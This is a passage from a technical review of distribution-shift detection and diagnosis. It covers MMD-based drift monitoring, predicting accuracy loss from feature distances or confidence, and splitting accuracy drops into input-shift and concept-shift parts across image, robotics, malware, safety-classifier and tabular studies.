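Companies that monitor deployed models mostly test one column at a time, which takes little compute and is easy to report. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) evaluated several joint tests as an alternative at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They first tested on standard artificial data streams in which P(X) stays fixed and only P(Y|X) changes. Joint MMD detected the change in all five families of streams. Tests on the separate columns, including the label column, missed it in two, which suggests that joint MMD was responding there to the link between inputs and labels.

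The main experiment used a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. The table has no outcome column, so the researchers constructed labels using two rules. One, based on the visual similarity of items, assigns label 1 to about 22% of rows, and the other, based on the similarity of their text, assigns it to about 45%. The researchers simulated drift by switching some rows from the first rule to the second, leaving the inputs unchanged. They cut the table into 50 consecutive blocks of about 2.75 million rows and compared each block with a fixed reference sample of 100,000 rows, using 11 columns. To reduce the computation needed for MMD, they approximated the kernel with 200 random Fourier features.

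In the strong scenarios, about 26% of the labels in a fully drifted block change. Averaged over four patterns of drift (sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring), the MMD statistic had a correlation of r = 0.940 with the size of the drift. It flagged 80.4% of the drifted blocks and 3.2% of the others, taking under three seconds per block. In the weak scenarios, about 1.4% of the labels in a fully drifted block change, and MMD flagged no drifted blocks. Its correlation with the drift was about −0.09, so lowering the threshold alone would probably not have fixed this.

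The strong result is less certain than it appears from the averages, because it comes from a single run per scenario and a detection rate such as 20 out of 21 blocks has a 95% interval from 77% to 99%. The researchers set the threshold using 29 undrifted blocks from one scenario, and also counted those blocks in the reported false alarm rate. One of them, which had an unusual daytime traffic pattern, largely determined the threshold. That pattern was a natural change in the inputs, and a joint test responds to such changes as well as to changes in the label given the input.

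The choice of sample affected the results as much as the choice of statistic. The team could run exact MMD only on subsamples of 3,000 rows, and it flagged 98.4% of the undrifted blocks, even though the same code had closely reproduced the results of Rabanser and colleagues on images. The researchers suspect that the median heuristic caused the false alarms, because it gave each block a slightly different kernel width. Column-by-column tests flagged every block because identifier columns with up to 5.9 million distinct values always differed from the reference.

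The task is also easier than detecting a pure change in P(Y|X), because moving rows from the first rule to the second changes P(Y) too. In a fully drifted block of the strong scenarios, the share of label 1 rises from about 22% to about 32%. Counting the labels would reveal that without using the inputs, and Pullu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can pick up the change in P(Y). In the weak scenarios the share rises by only about 0.6 percentage points. If the rows were independent, that would still be roughly four standard errors, so counting labels might have detected the drift better than the joint tests did, unless natural variation between blocks hid a change of that size.

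## How well MMD predicts a loss of accuracy

At Trendyol, MMD had a correlation of 0.940 with the size of the simulated drift, but people who run a model usually want to know how many more mistakes it now makes. Papers on domain adaptation often assume that a larger MMD between source and target features means worse transfer. The theoretical bounds don't show this, because they put an upper limit on the target error but don't predict it. An experiment can test the assumption if it covers many shifts, measures both distance and accuracy on each, and withholds the labels of each new target from the predictor.

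### Twelve ImageNet classifiers

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, ran the main early test of this kind. They took 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, from the old AlexNet to a ResNet with 152 layers, including three trained on artificially altered images to make them more robust. They tested them on three groups of shifted data:

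- Synthetic shifts come from ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as noise, fog and blur to images at five strengths.
- Natural shifts come from six datasets that share classes with ImageNet but differ in how people collected the images. Three are versions of ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original collection. The others contain video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.
- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs, chosen because an ImageNet classifier gets them wrong.

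For each classifier, Guillory and colleagues computed the distance between its second-to-last-layer features on ordinary ImageNet images and on images with each of 11 types of corruption. Using the labels of the corrupted images, they fitted a straight line from distance to accuracy gap. For a new target, they measured the distance without labels and used the line to predict the gap.

The experiment used MMD with a linear kernel, which is the distance between the two mean feature vectors, so it doesn't directly test MMD with a Gaussian kernel. However, the Fréchet distance, which also compares covariances, did no better on natural shifts. With thousands of features, a Gaussian kernel also responds mostly to means and covariances, so using one would probably not have changed the result much.

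Guillory and colleagues compared the distances with two measures based on confidence, the highest class probability that the classifier assigns to an image. Average confidence is an estimate of accuracy, since a classifier with well-calibrated probabilities is right 70% of the time when its average confidence is 70%. Neural networks are often overconfident, so they proposed the difference of confidences, which is the average confidence on the source minus that on the target. Suppose a classifier has 75% accuracy and 85% average confidence on the source, and 70% average confidence on the target. Average confidence gives an estimated target accuracy of 70%. The difference of confidences is 15 points, and subtracting it from the source accuracy gives 60%. The second estimate is better if the classifier is about equally overconfident in both domains. The difference of confidences can also replace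 a distance as an input to the regression.

The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy in percentage points, ignoring its sign.

| Method | Corruptions not used for fitting | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Classifier that separates source from target (AUC) | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
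| Average confidence, no regression | 7.5 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences, no regression | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| Difference of confidences, with regression | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |

(The paper's text gives 9.2 for average confidence on natural shifts, and its results table gives 8.7.)

On natural shifts, predictions from MMD had less than half the error of assuming no drop in accuracy, so MMD gives some information about the drop. But average confidence did about as well without any regression or labelled corruptions. MMD showed no visible benefit over average confidence, though their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that MMD is worse. The difference of confidences had half the error of MMD. Replacing the straight line with a small neural network did not change the ranking on natural shifts.

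### Why the fitted line did not carry over

As a corruption such as noise or blur gets more severe, the features move further from those of clean images and the classifier makes more errors. A line relating MMD to error that is fitted to some corruptions therefore works for others. Sketches and video frames are different kinds of shift rather than different severities of the same one, so there is less reason to expect a single line to fit both.

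The slope of the fitted line depends on how much of the features' movement lies along the directions that the classifier's last layer uses, because MMD also counts movement in other directions. Suppose accuracy falls by 10 points for each unit that the mean features move along the directions in use, and the corruptions used to fit the line move them 0.8 units along those directions for each unit of total distance. The line then predicts a loss of 8 points per unit of distance. If a new camera moves the features by three units in total but only 0.6 along the directions in use, accuracy falls by 6 points and the line predicts 24. If another shift moves them by one unit, all along the directions in use, accuracy falls by 10 points and the line predicts 8. MMD measures the distance correctly in both cases, but the line converts it to the wrong loss of accuracy.

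One result from Guillory and colleagues fits this explanation well. On natural shifts, the measures based on separating source from target had the highest correlations with the true accuracy gap after the confidence measures. Yet they gave the worst predictions, because the correlation describes a line fitted to the natural shifts, while the predictions used a line fitted to corruptions. An analyst without target labels can't fit a line to the natural shifts. A correlation between distance and accuracy computed afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the distance would have predicted the loss.

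The slope also depends on the classifier. MMD looked uninformative when Guillory and colleagues plotted all 12 classifiers together, since each network has its own feature scale, but the correlation was much higher for a single ResNet-18. A smaller MMD for one network therefore doesn't show that it will transfer better than another. The classifier's training also matters. The difference of confidences outperformed average confidence on natural shifts for every classifier except the one trained with two kinds of image alteration at once. Guillory and colleagues suspect that corruptions are a poor basis for fitting when a classifier is already robust to similar changes.

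The ranking changes when the lines are fitted on natural shifts instead. MMD then predicted accuracy on the second group of corruptions with an error of 6.0 points, compared with 7.5 for average confidence and 9.6 for the difference of confidences. The slope for the difference of confidences therefore also varies between kinds of shift, although this measure transferred better from corruptions to natural shifts, which is the direction that matters more in practice.

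No method predicted the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-A well. Accuracy was on average 87 points lower than on ordinary images, and even the best prediction from a line fitted to corruptions was off by 39 points. If the MMD regression always underestimated the drop, it predicted only about 13 points. A distance would fail here because people chose the images that a classifier had mislabeled. Suppose that a classifier labels every image in some region of its feature space "dog", and 90% of them are dogs. A collection of only its mistakes keeps the other 10%. Their features can still look like those of dogs, but the probability of "dog" given the features has fallen from 0.9 to zero. This is a concept shift in feature space, which MMD on the features does not measure.

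### Where distance does track performance

Two studies from 2024 found a clearer link, both in settings where P(Y|X) stays the same by design. Neither gives MMD the credit.

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, produced shifts of adjustable size with an image generator, which turns random vectors into images. They trained classifiers on images from one region of the vector space and tested them on images from regions that overlapped with it less and less. Accuracy fell steadily, although the test images looked much like the training images. They measured the shift as the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image, and the drop in accuracy was mostly linear in this distance on their imitations of CIFAR-10.

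The slope of the line again differed between models. Classifiers trained with random image alterations lost less accuracy per unit of distance, though they still lost around 10 points on some shifts. Doubling the number of training images from the same region did not make a classifier more robust, but training on images from the whole vector space eliminated the drop. The improvement came from covering the target inputs, as the theory of coverage under covariate shift suggests.

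Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested MMD directly in neuroscience in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*. They recorded how neurons in the visual cortex of seven macaques responded to 8,233 pictures over 109 sessions. A linear model then predicted each neuron's response from the features of a pretrained image network. For each session, they held out pictures in 15 different ways, such as by highest contrast or lowest saturation. When they held out the pictures with the highest values of an attribute, the models kept between 20% and 66% of their performance on ordinary test pictures, depending on the network and the attribute.

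Madan and colleagues compared three distances between training and test pictures: MMD, a measure based on a classifier that separates the two sets, and the average cosine distance from each test picture to the nearest training picture. Across all 15 splits and sessions, the nearest-picture distance had a rank correlation of −0.45 with performance, and MMD and the classifier measure had weaker correlations. In a separate test the nearest-picture distance had a correlation of −0.49, but the researchers had chosen the test pictures by cosine distance in the same kind of features, which favours a cosine measure. A rank correlation of −0.45 leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained.

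The nearest-neighbour distance may do better than MMD because it measures coverage and ignores proportions. In the two earlier coverage examples, MMD² was 0.637 where the source covered the target and only 0.008 where it did not. The nearest-neighbour distances were zero and 0.1, which rank the examples correctly. Madan and colleagues' formula may also have made MMD a worse predictor, because it includes self-pairs, which raise the estimate more in sessions with fewer pictures and so make sessions harder to compare.

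Nearest-neighbour distance also depends on sample size, since a larger source sample brings the nearest neighbours closer even when the source distribution stays the same. Because it does not use labels, it can also miss concept shift. These experiments contained no concept shift, since a neuron's response to a picture does not depend on which split the picture belongs to.

### A robot policy under seven perturbations

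Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, studied Pi0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In each of four simulated suites, Pi0 learned ten tasks in sequence while rehearsing stored examples of earlier ones. It forgot almost nothing when tested on the original scenes. On seven kinds of altered scene, its success on earlier tasks often fell to about zero after it had learned one or two more.

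Some alterations did far more harm than others. The table gives average success rates just after Pi0 had learned each task.

| Suite | Original scenes | Lighting changed | Camera moved | Robot starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79% | 86% | 46% | 26% |
| Object | 91% | 87% | 68% | 21% |
| Goal | 72% | 63% | 48% | 26% |
| LIBERO-10 | 56% | 38% | 9% | 22% |

In the Spatial suite, new lighting did not lower success, though some of the lighting results come from as few as four scenes per task.

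Ruiz and colleagues measured MMD² between the features from original and altered scenes for each task and training stage. The tasks and stages with a large MMD² were mostly the same for all seven alterations, with average correlations between alterations of 0.67 to 0.77. In the two easier suites, the pattern of success rates was also similar across alterations. They took these similarities as a sign of a common cause inside the model. They did not report a correlation between MMD² and success, so the study shows that MMD detected changes in the features, but not that it measured harm to performance.

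Three details would also complicate such a correlation. In the two harder suites, most success rates on earlier tasks were zero, so MMD² varied where success did not. The kernel width was recomputed for each comparison, which makes the values hard to rank. The robot's own movements also determine what it sees next, so a robot that misses an object ends up with unusual images, and the failure itself can cause a large MMD².

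Another experiment suggests a conditional mismatch in the feature space. Ruiz and colleagues fitted a linear map from the features on original scenes to the position of the object. This map did badly on altered scenes, but a map fitted to the altered scenes recovered much of the position information in most cases. The features apparently still contained the position but encoded it differently. The first map may also have failed partly because it was extrapolating, since a linear map can be very inaccurate on features outside the range it was fitted to.

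### Retraining malware classifiers when MMD rises

Malware developers change their code to try to evade detection, so classifiers go out of date. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, used MMD to decide when to retrain. They sorted 23,190 Android samples from five malware families by date, split each family into batches of 50, and trained classifiers to distinguish the families. They compared each batch with the one before using an MMD permutation test, and retrained when the p-value was low.

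For a small neural network, accuracy averaged over 20 pairs of families was 82.5% without retraining, 96.7% with retraining at every batch and 93.8% with retraining triggered by MMD. The trigger led to about 69% fewer retrainings than retraining at every batch. These results show that retraining helps, but not how much the timing of the MMD alarms contributed, because the study compares the trigger only with never retraining and always retraining. Retraining at every third batch would involve about as many retrainings as the trigger and might recover most of the accuracy without any test.

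The setting was favourable in other ways. Each batch contained a single family, so MMD compared P(X|Y) for one class. A deployed system would have to know the family of each new sample to do this. The classifiers were also tuned on the test samples, which the paper describes as giving an upper limit on performance. Comparing each batch with the previous one can miss slow drift, which can add up to a large change without any single step being big enough to trigger the test.

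A different trigger, which fits a boundary around the bulk of the data with a one-class support vector machine and tracks the share of samples outside it, was more accurate. For the same network it reached 94.9% accuracy and avoided about 65% of the retrainings. Berruz Chungata and colleagues suggest that MMD also reacts to changes that do not matter to the classifier. This is plausible given how MMD weights directions, but they did not test it. The other trigger also retrained this network slightly more often, which may partly explain its higher accuracy.

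### Safety classifiers and harmless traffic

Safety classifiers screen the prompts that people send to language models. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored four of them for shift. Each test stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful prompts from a different collection. One monitor computed the unbiased MMD² between the second-to-last-layer features of a 100-prompt window and those of a reference sample, with a fixed kernel width and a permutation threshold.

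The MMD monitor raised an alarm on all 120 shifted streams, always at the first full window. On harmless prompts, it raised false alarms in 0% to 10% of windows, depending on the classifier, though with only 30 windows for each. The alarm came equally fast for every classifier and type of shift, so it gave no indication of severity. Leong did not measure whether accuracy had fallen.

Much of the shift was also a change in label shares, from all harmless to mostly harmful. For a given change in label shares, MMD is largest when the features separate the classes well. A safety classifier that correctly recognises a surge of harmful prompts would therefore trigger this alarm without making any more mistakes.

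A second monitor used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare distributions of the classifier's scores. Leong calibrated it on one collection of harmless prompts and then tested it on a mixture that included chat, programming and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Leong had removed the prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe, so the classifier passed every remaining prompt and the alarms came from differences among safe scores. When Leong set the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture, the false alarm rate fell to 2.6%.

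The filter removed 62% of the creative-writing prompts before the monitor saw them. If those prompts were harmless, the new traffic did cause many errors. A count of alarms can't show whether they were harmless, but reading a few dozen of them could.

MMD should be at least as prone to this kind of false alarm as a test on scores, because it also responds to feature changes that don't affect the score. The same remedy applies. Including the normal variety of traffic in the reference sample removes alarms about known harmless variation, but not about new kinds of harmless traffic, which the monitor can't distinguish from other changes.

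### Confidence as an alternative

The difference of confidences is the difference in the mean of a single function, the classifier's confidence, whereas MMD takes the largest difference in means over a whole set of functions. The difference of confidences is therefore unaffected by changes that leave the confidence unchanged. Unlike MMD, it also has a sign, so it can indicate that a target is easier than the source.

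The classifier from the first section shows the advantage and its limit. It is right in 60% of cases with X = 0 and 90% of cases with X = 1, and here its confidence equals these rates.

| Domain | MMD² from the source | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 50% ones | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Target with 90% zeros | 0.126 | 63% | 63% |
| Target with 90% ones | 0.126 | 87% | 87% |
| Same inputs as the source, every label flipped | 0 | 75% | 25% |

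Under covariate shift, if a classifier's confidence at every input equals its probability of being correct, its average confidence equals its accuracy on any target domain. Both MMD and average confidence fail completely in the last row. Confidence depends only on the input, so average confidence stays the same when P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not.

Real shifts lie between these cases. Guillory and colleagues found that confidence-based predictions overestimated accuracy on nearly all natural shifts. Networks stay confident on many unfamiliar images that they get wrong, and the difference of confidences corrects only for the overconfidence already present on the source. This method had its largest error on ImageNet-A, where selecting images that a network had misclassified changed the relation between features and labels. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced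 that error from 38.8 to 29.2 points, but MMD's error stayed above 72 points.

A small labelled sample is a useful baseline for all of these methods. If an analyst labels n random target examples and counts the model's mistakes, the resulting accuracy estimate has an average error of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. At an accuracy of 60%, 14 labels give an average error of 10.4 points, the same as the MMD regression on natural shifts, and about 61 labels match the 5.0 points of the difference of confidences. The labelled sample works under any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the analyst draws the examples at random from the target and labels them correctly.

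## Dividing an accuracy drop between marginal and conditional shift

A labelled target sample shows how much accuracy a model has lost. Combined with labelled source data, it can also show how much of the loss comes from a change in P(X) and how much from a change in P(Y|X). These two changes usually require different fixes.

Suppose a classifier is right in 95% of source cases with X = 1 and 60% of those with X = 0. Half of the source cases have X = 1, so its source accuracy is 77.5%. In the target, only 10% of cases have X = 1. P(Y|X) has also changed, so the classifier is right in 80% of target cases with X = 1 and still in 60% of those with X = 0. Its target accuracy is 62%, a drop of 15.5 percentage points.

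One way to divide the drop is to change P(X) and P(Y|X) one at a time. With the target's inputs and the source's P(Y|X), accuracy would be 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.5%. With the source's inputs and the target's P(Y|X), it would be 70%.

| Order of changes | Points lost to P(X) | Points lost to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) first | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| P(Y\|X) first | 8.0 | 7.5 |

The shift in P(Y|X) accounts for a tenth of the drop if we change P(X) first, and nearly half if we change P(Y|X) first. Both calculations are correct. Accuracy fell by 15 points at X = 1 and stayed the same at X = 0, so the loss from the shift in P(Y|X) is 15 points times the share of cases with X = 1, which is 10% in the target and 50% in the source. The size of this loss depends on which input distribution the analyst chooses, just as CMMD depends on the choice of R.

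*Why Did the Model Fail?* uses a cooperative game to divide the total drop among the shifts. The standard solution, the Shapley value, averages each shift's contribution over all orders in which the shifts can be applied. Here it would assign 11.0 points to P(X) and 4.5 to P(Y|X). But averaging does not help if some target inputs never occur in the source, because there is no data for estimating the model's accuracy on them under the source's P(Y|X).

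### A shared input distribution

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare P(Y|X) only on inputs that are reasonably common in both domains. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probability of input x in the source and the target. Their shared distribution s gives each input a probability proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This expression is small wherever p(x) or q(x) is small. In the example, it is 0.083 at X = 1 and 0.321 at X = 0. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives s(1) = 0.206 and s(0) = 0.794.

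Let a_S(x) and a_T(x) be the model's accuracy at input x in the source and the target. The drop in accuracy is then a sum of three terms:

- E_p[a_S(X)] − E_s[a_S(X)] is the common-input loss. It is large if the model is less accurate on inputs that both domains contain than on the source as a whole.
- E_s[a_S(X) − a_T(X)] is the loss from P(Y|X), measured on the shared inputs.
- E_s[a_T(X)] − E_q[a_T(X)] is the new-input loss. It is large if the model does badly on target inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

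In the example, source accuracy is 77.5%. Moving to the shared inputs lowers accuracy by 10.3 points to 67.2%, changing P(Y|X) lowers it by 3.1 points to 64.1%, and moving to the target's inputs lowers it by 2.1 points to 62%. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between common-input and new-input loss can be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating the two losses as similar in practice.

Other choices of s are possible. With s proportional to the smaller of p and q, the losses are 11.7, 2.5 and 1.3 points. Another option weights each input by p + q but leaves out inputs that are much more common in one domain than in the other. In the example, X = 1 is five times as common in the source as in the target, and it is the only input at which P(Y|X) changed. If the cut-off excludes it, the loss from P(Y|X) is zero. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions were not very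 sensitive to the choice of s, but an analyst whose domains barely overlap should try more than one.

The accuracy drop from the shift in P(Y|X) is also an average, so gains at some inputs can cancel losses at others. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore first look for subgroups with an unacceptably large drop, then for the variables that explain it.

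### Estimation with a domain classifier

Estimating s does not require estimating p or q separately. Cai and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source data and on labelled target data.
2. Pool the inputs and train a classifier to predict the probability π(x) that an input comes from the target.
3. Weight each source example by π(x) and each target example by 1 − π(x). These weights are for equal sample sizes, and a simple formula corrects them for unequal ones.
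4. Compute the weighted accuracy in each domain. These are the two averages over the shared distribution.

In the example, π is 0.167 at X = 1 and 0.643 at X = 0. The weighted source accuracy is (0.167 × 95% + 0.643 × 60%) / (0.167 + 0.643) = 67.2%, as before. The weights π never exceed 1, whereas the weights P_T(x)/P_S(x) for covariate shift have no upper limit. Cai and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, which makes it possible to compute confidence intervals.

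The method needs enough target labels to measure accuracy, which is usually far fewer than training a new model requires. Measuring a small loss precisely still takes a sizeable sample. With exact weights, a very large source sample and 1,000 target labels, the 3.1-point loss from P(Y|X) has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so its 95% interval runs from about zero to six points.

A poor domain classifier biases the result toward concept shift. If it gives every input a probability of 0.5, all the weights are equal, and the method attributes the entire 15.5-point drop to P(Y|X). An analyst who finds that concept shift explains almost all of the drop should check whether the domain classifier failed to learn how the inputs differ.

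### Matching the repair to the loss

When the common-input loss is large, a reasonable repair is to reweight the source examples to resemble the target. When the loss from P(Y|X) is large, a reasonable repair is to add features or collect new target data. When the new-input loss is large, it is to label examples of the inputs that the source lacks. Namkoong gives the same pairings in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*.

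Cai and colleagues tested these pairs by using US census data to predict whether a person has a job. They constructed each shift themselves, so they knew which loss should be large.

| Constructed shift | Largest loss | Repair | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Virginia without data on education, used in Maryland | P(Y\|X) | Add education as a feature | 61% to 70% |
| Trained only on people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | New inputs | Train on new data from all ages | 66% to 73% |
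| Trained with too many people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | Changed inputs, with more common-input loss than in the row above | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |

In the age experiments, age was the domain classifier's most important feature, so the classifier also identified the cause. The experiments show that the method can recover a known cause and that the suggested repair can work. They do not compare each repair with the alternatives in every row, so they are weaker evidence that the diagnosis picks the best repair.

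The decomposition shows where accuracy was lost, but not whether it can be recovered. Suppose the label in the opening example is binary. The model is right more than half the time at both inputs, so it already predicts the majority label at each, and no classifier that uses only X can exceed 62% in the target. Although the common-input loss is the largest, neither reweighting nor new labels would help, and only a new feature could raise accuracy.

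Relative regret, which Liu, Wang and colleagues use in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, is a useful check. It is the model's target error divided by the lowest target error that any model of the same type can reach, minus 1. It is zero in the example. For target B of the first section, where the labels flip, it is 0.9/0.1 − 1 = 8, and retraining on target labels would recover all of the lost accuracy. Estimating the lowest possible error takes more target labels than the decomposition does.

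### Features and labels in place of inputs

Cai and colleagues also applied the method to features by replacing X with Z = g(X). They used satellite images labelled by land use, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. They trained one network normally and the other with adversarial alignment.

For the ordinary network, most of the accuracy drop came from the change in the feature distribution, P(Z). Alignment reduced that part of the drop, but the part from the change in P(Y|Z) became much larger, and the aligned network was no more accurate on the target. Training had moved the mismatch from P(Z) to P(Y|Z), which can happen according to the theory of invariant features.

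The decomposition can also use the label in place of X, which matters because the ordinary version has no term for label shift. The first section's classifier is right on 90% of each class, so if the share of label 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and P(X|Y) stays the same, its accuracy stays at 90%. Yet the decomposition over inputs shows a loss of 5.8 points from P(Y|X) and a gain of 5.8 points from new inputs. Decomposing by label gives zero for all three terms. An analyst who suspects label shift should run both versions.

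### How common concept shift is in tables

Liu and colleagues applied the decomposition to WhyShift, a testbed of five datasets. The figures here come from the version they presented at NeurIPS 2023. Three of the datasets come from US census surveys and cover income, changes of address and public health insurance. The other two cover the severity of road accidents and the length of taxi rides. The domains are mostly states, cities or years. For each pair of domains, Liu and colleagues decomposed the accuracy drop of a tuned XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees.

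They also trained 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each and checked how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy. The table shows seven selected pairs. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that a linear fit on source accuracy explains.

| Task and domains | Drop in points | Share from P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
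| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

Earlier work on images found a strong linear relation between source and target accuracy, so picking the best model on the source was a good way to pick the best one for the target. Liu and colleagues found that this relation fails when a shift in P(Y|X) causes most of the accuracy drop. The two source-target pairs with little loss from P(Y|X) do have the highest R². Among the other five, however, R² does not fall as the share of the drop from P(Y|X) rises, and it is lowest for the accident data, where that share is only 60%. Seven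 hand-picked pairs can establish only a rough pattern.

Liu and colleagues report that, across the whole testbed, concept shift (a change in P(Y|X)) explains more than half of the accuracy drop in 87.2% of 169 source–target pairs, and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. Their introduction says that 80% of pairs mainly suffer from concept shift. They describe the 169 as the pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, but 169 is also the number of all possible pairs in the six natural settings, one of which has a drop of only 6.4 points. The 87.2% also doesn't match a total of 169, since 147 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. The percentages probably describe a smaller group of pairs with large drops. It is safe to conclude that concept shift dominates in most of the cases where accuracy fell a lot.

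Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) have since expanded the paper and renamed it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. In the August 2025 revision, they cover eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, up from 22 methods and 86,000 configurations. They again find that changes in P(Y|X) are the most prevalent, and that algorithms designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones.

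In a follow-up, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), Zeng, Liu and colleagues examined many more pairs. For each of the three census tasks, they paired 51 source domains (drawn from the states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico) with 50 targets each, which gives 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all. They conclude that the shifts are mainly changes in P(Y|X). However, the follow-up reuses the testbed's census tasks, so it is not independent evidence. Their chart also shows only the 500 pairs per task with the largest loss from P(Y|X), which favours their conclusion.

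### A benchmark that points the other way

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found a different pattern in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which tested 19 kinds of model on 15 binary classification tasks. Source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. The size of the accuracy gap correlated at about 0.7 with the change in label proportions, but had no clear relation to their measure of concept shift. They tentatively attribute the rest of the gap to covariate shift.

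Part of the disagreement comes from differences in calculation. The R² values in WhyShift measure how well source accuracy identifies the best model within each task. The correlation of 0.81 instead pools all the tasks, and it can be high even if source accuracy is a poor guide within each one, because a task that is easy in the source tends to be easy in the target. A link to label shares is also compatible with concept shift, because a change in P(Y) usually changes P(Y|X) too.

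The domains differ as well. Both benchmarks include the health insurance task, but Gardner and colleagues train on people without a disability and test on people with one, or the reverse, while Liu and colleagues compare states and years. On the income task, the gap between regions in TableShift is 1.25 points, compared with 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico. How common concept shift appears therefore depends on which domains researchers compare. Gardner and colleagues also tested methods that align the training domains, including one with an MMD penalty. These methods tended to narrow the gap by lowering source accuracy, without raising target accuracy.

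### Missing variables as the explanation

Liu and colleagues conjecture that tables suffer more from concept shift than images do because tables leave out variables that affect the label. The pixels of a photograph usually contain everything a person needs to name the object, so people in any domain would give the same label. A row of census data leaves out the local economy, so two people with identical rows can have different incomes in different states.

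Zeng and colleagues make the same contrast with images, but they rely on earlier work for the image side instead of measuring it. One measured case, the ordinary satellite network, fits their claim, since most of its accuracy loss came from changed features. ImageNet-A is a counterexample to any general rule, because it has concept shift in feature space.

If missing variables cause the shift in P(Y|X), adding them should shrink the resulting loss. Adding one did so in Maryland, but the researchers had removed that variable themselves. Liu and colleagues provide a better test with the income model that moves from California to Puerto Rico. Its loss was concentrated among college graduates in jobs such as management, finance and education, where language matters. When Liu and colleagues added English proficiency from the census survey, the drop fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same feature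 made no significant difference when the model moved from California to South Dakota.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, tested the explanation on eight of the TableShift datasets. They grouped the features into those that clearly cause the label, those that arguably do, and all available ones. XGBoost's average target accuracy was 69.9% with the clear causes, 76.7% with the arguable ones added and 77.0% with all features. Source accuracy rose less, from 81.2% to 85.2%, so the gap narrowed by about three points. A neural network's target accuracy was slightly lower with all features (73.3%) than with only the clear and arguable causes (73.8%). Most of the gain from adding features came from those with a plausible link to the label.

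Their direct measurements of concept shift are less useful. They estimate how much information the domain carries about the label once the features are known, and report values near 2 for seven of the eight datasets. A yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit, so these values are not evidence that concept shift is larger than the other kinds.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested the opposite strategy, keeping only features with a stable causal link to the label, on many tabular datasets. The causal techniques did not improve accuracy on new domains. Together, these results suggest that missing variables cause some concept shifts and that adding well-chosen features can repair them, but they don't give an analyst a general way to tell which feature is missing.

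### Where a few target labels help most

When no such feature is available, the remaining way to repair concept shift is to label target examples, and the diagnosis can help choose them. Liu and colleagues train one model on the source and one on the target, both weighted towards the shared inputs, and then fit a small decision tree to find where their predictions differ most. In Puerto Rico, the tree identified the group of graduates described above. Adding 250 labelled examples from that group to the training data improved target accuracy more than adding 250 random target examples. They present this result as an illustration, and finding the group already required labelled target data.

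Zeng and colleagues tested how well a model can adapt to the target using 32 labelled examples from it. They wrote each table row as text, converted it to a vector with a language model, and trained a small neural network on the source vectors. They then continued training on the 32 target examples and used another 32 to choose the settings. They measured performance by macro F1, which balances false positives against missed cases and averages over the classes.

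On the health insurance task, the 32 examples raised the score by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest loss from P(Y|X). On the income task, the gain over using all 64 labels to choose the settings was small. Target labels therefore helped most where the decomposition attributed the largest loss to P(Y|X), although even there the benefit depended on the task.
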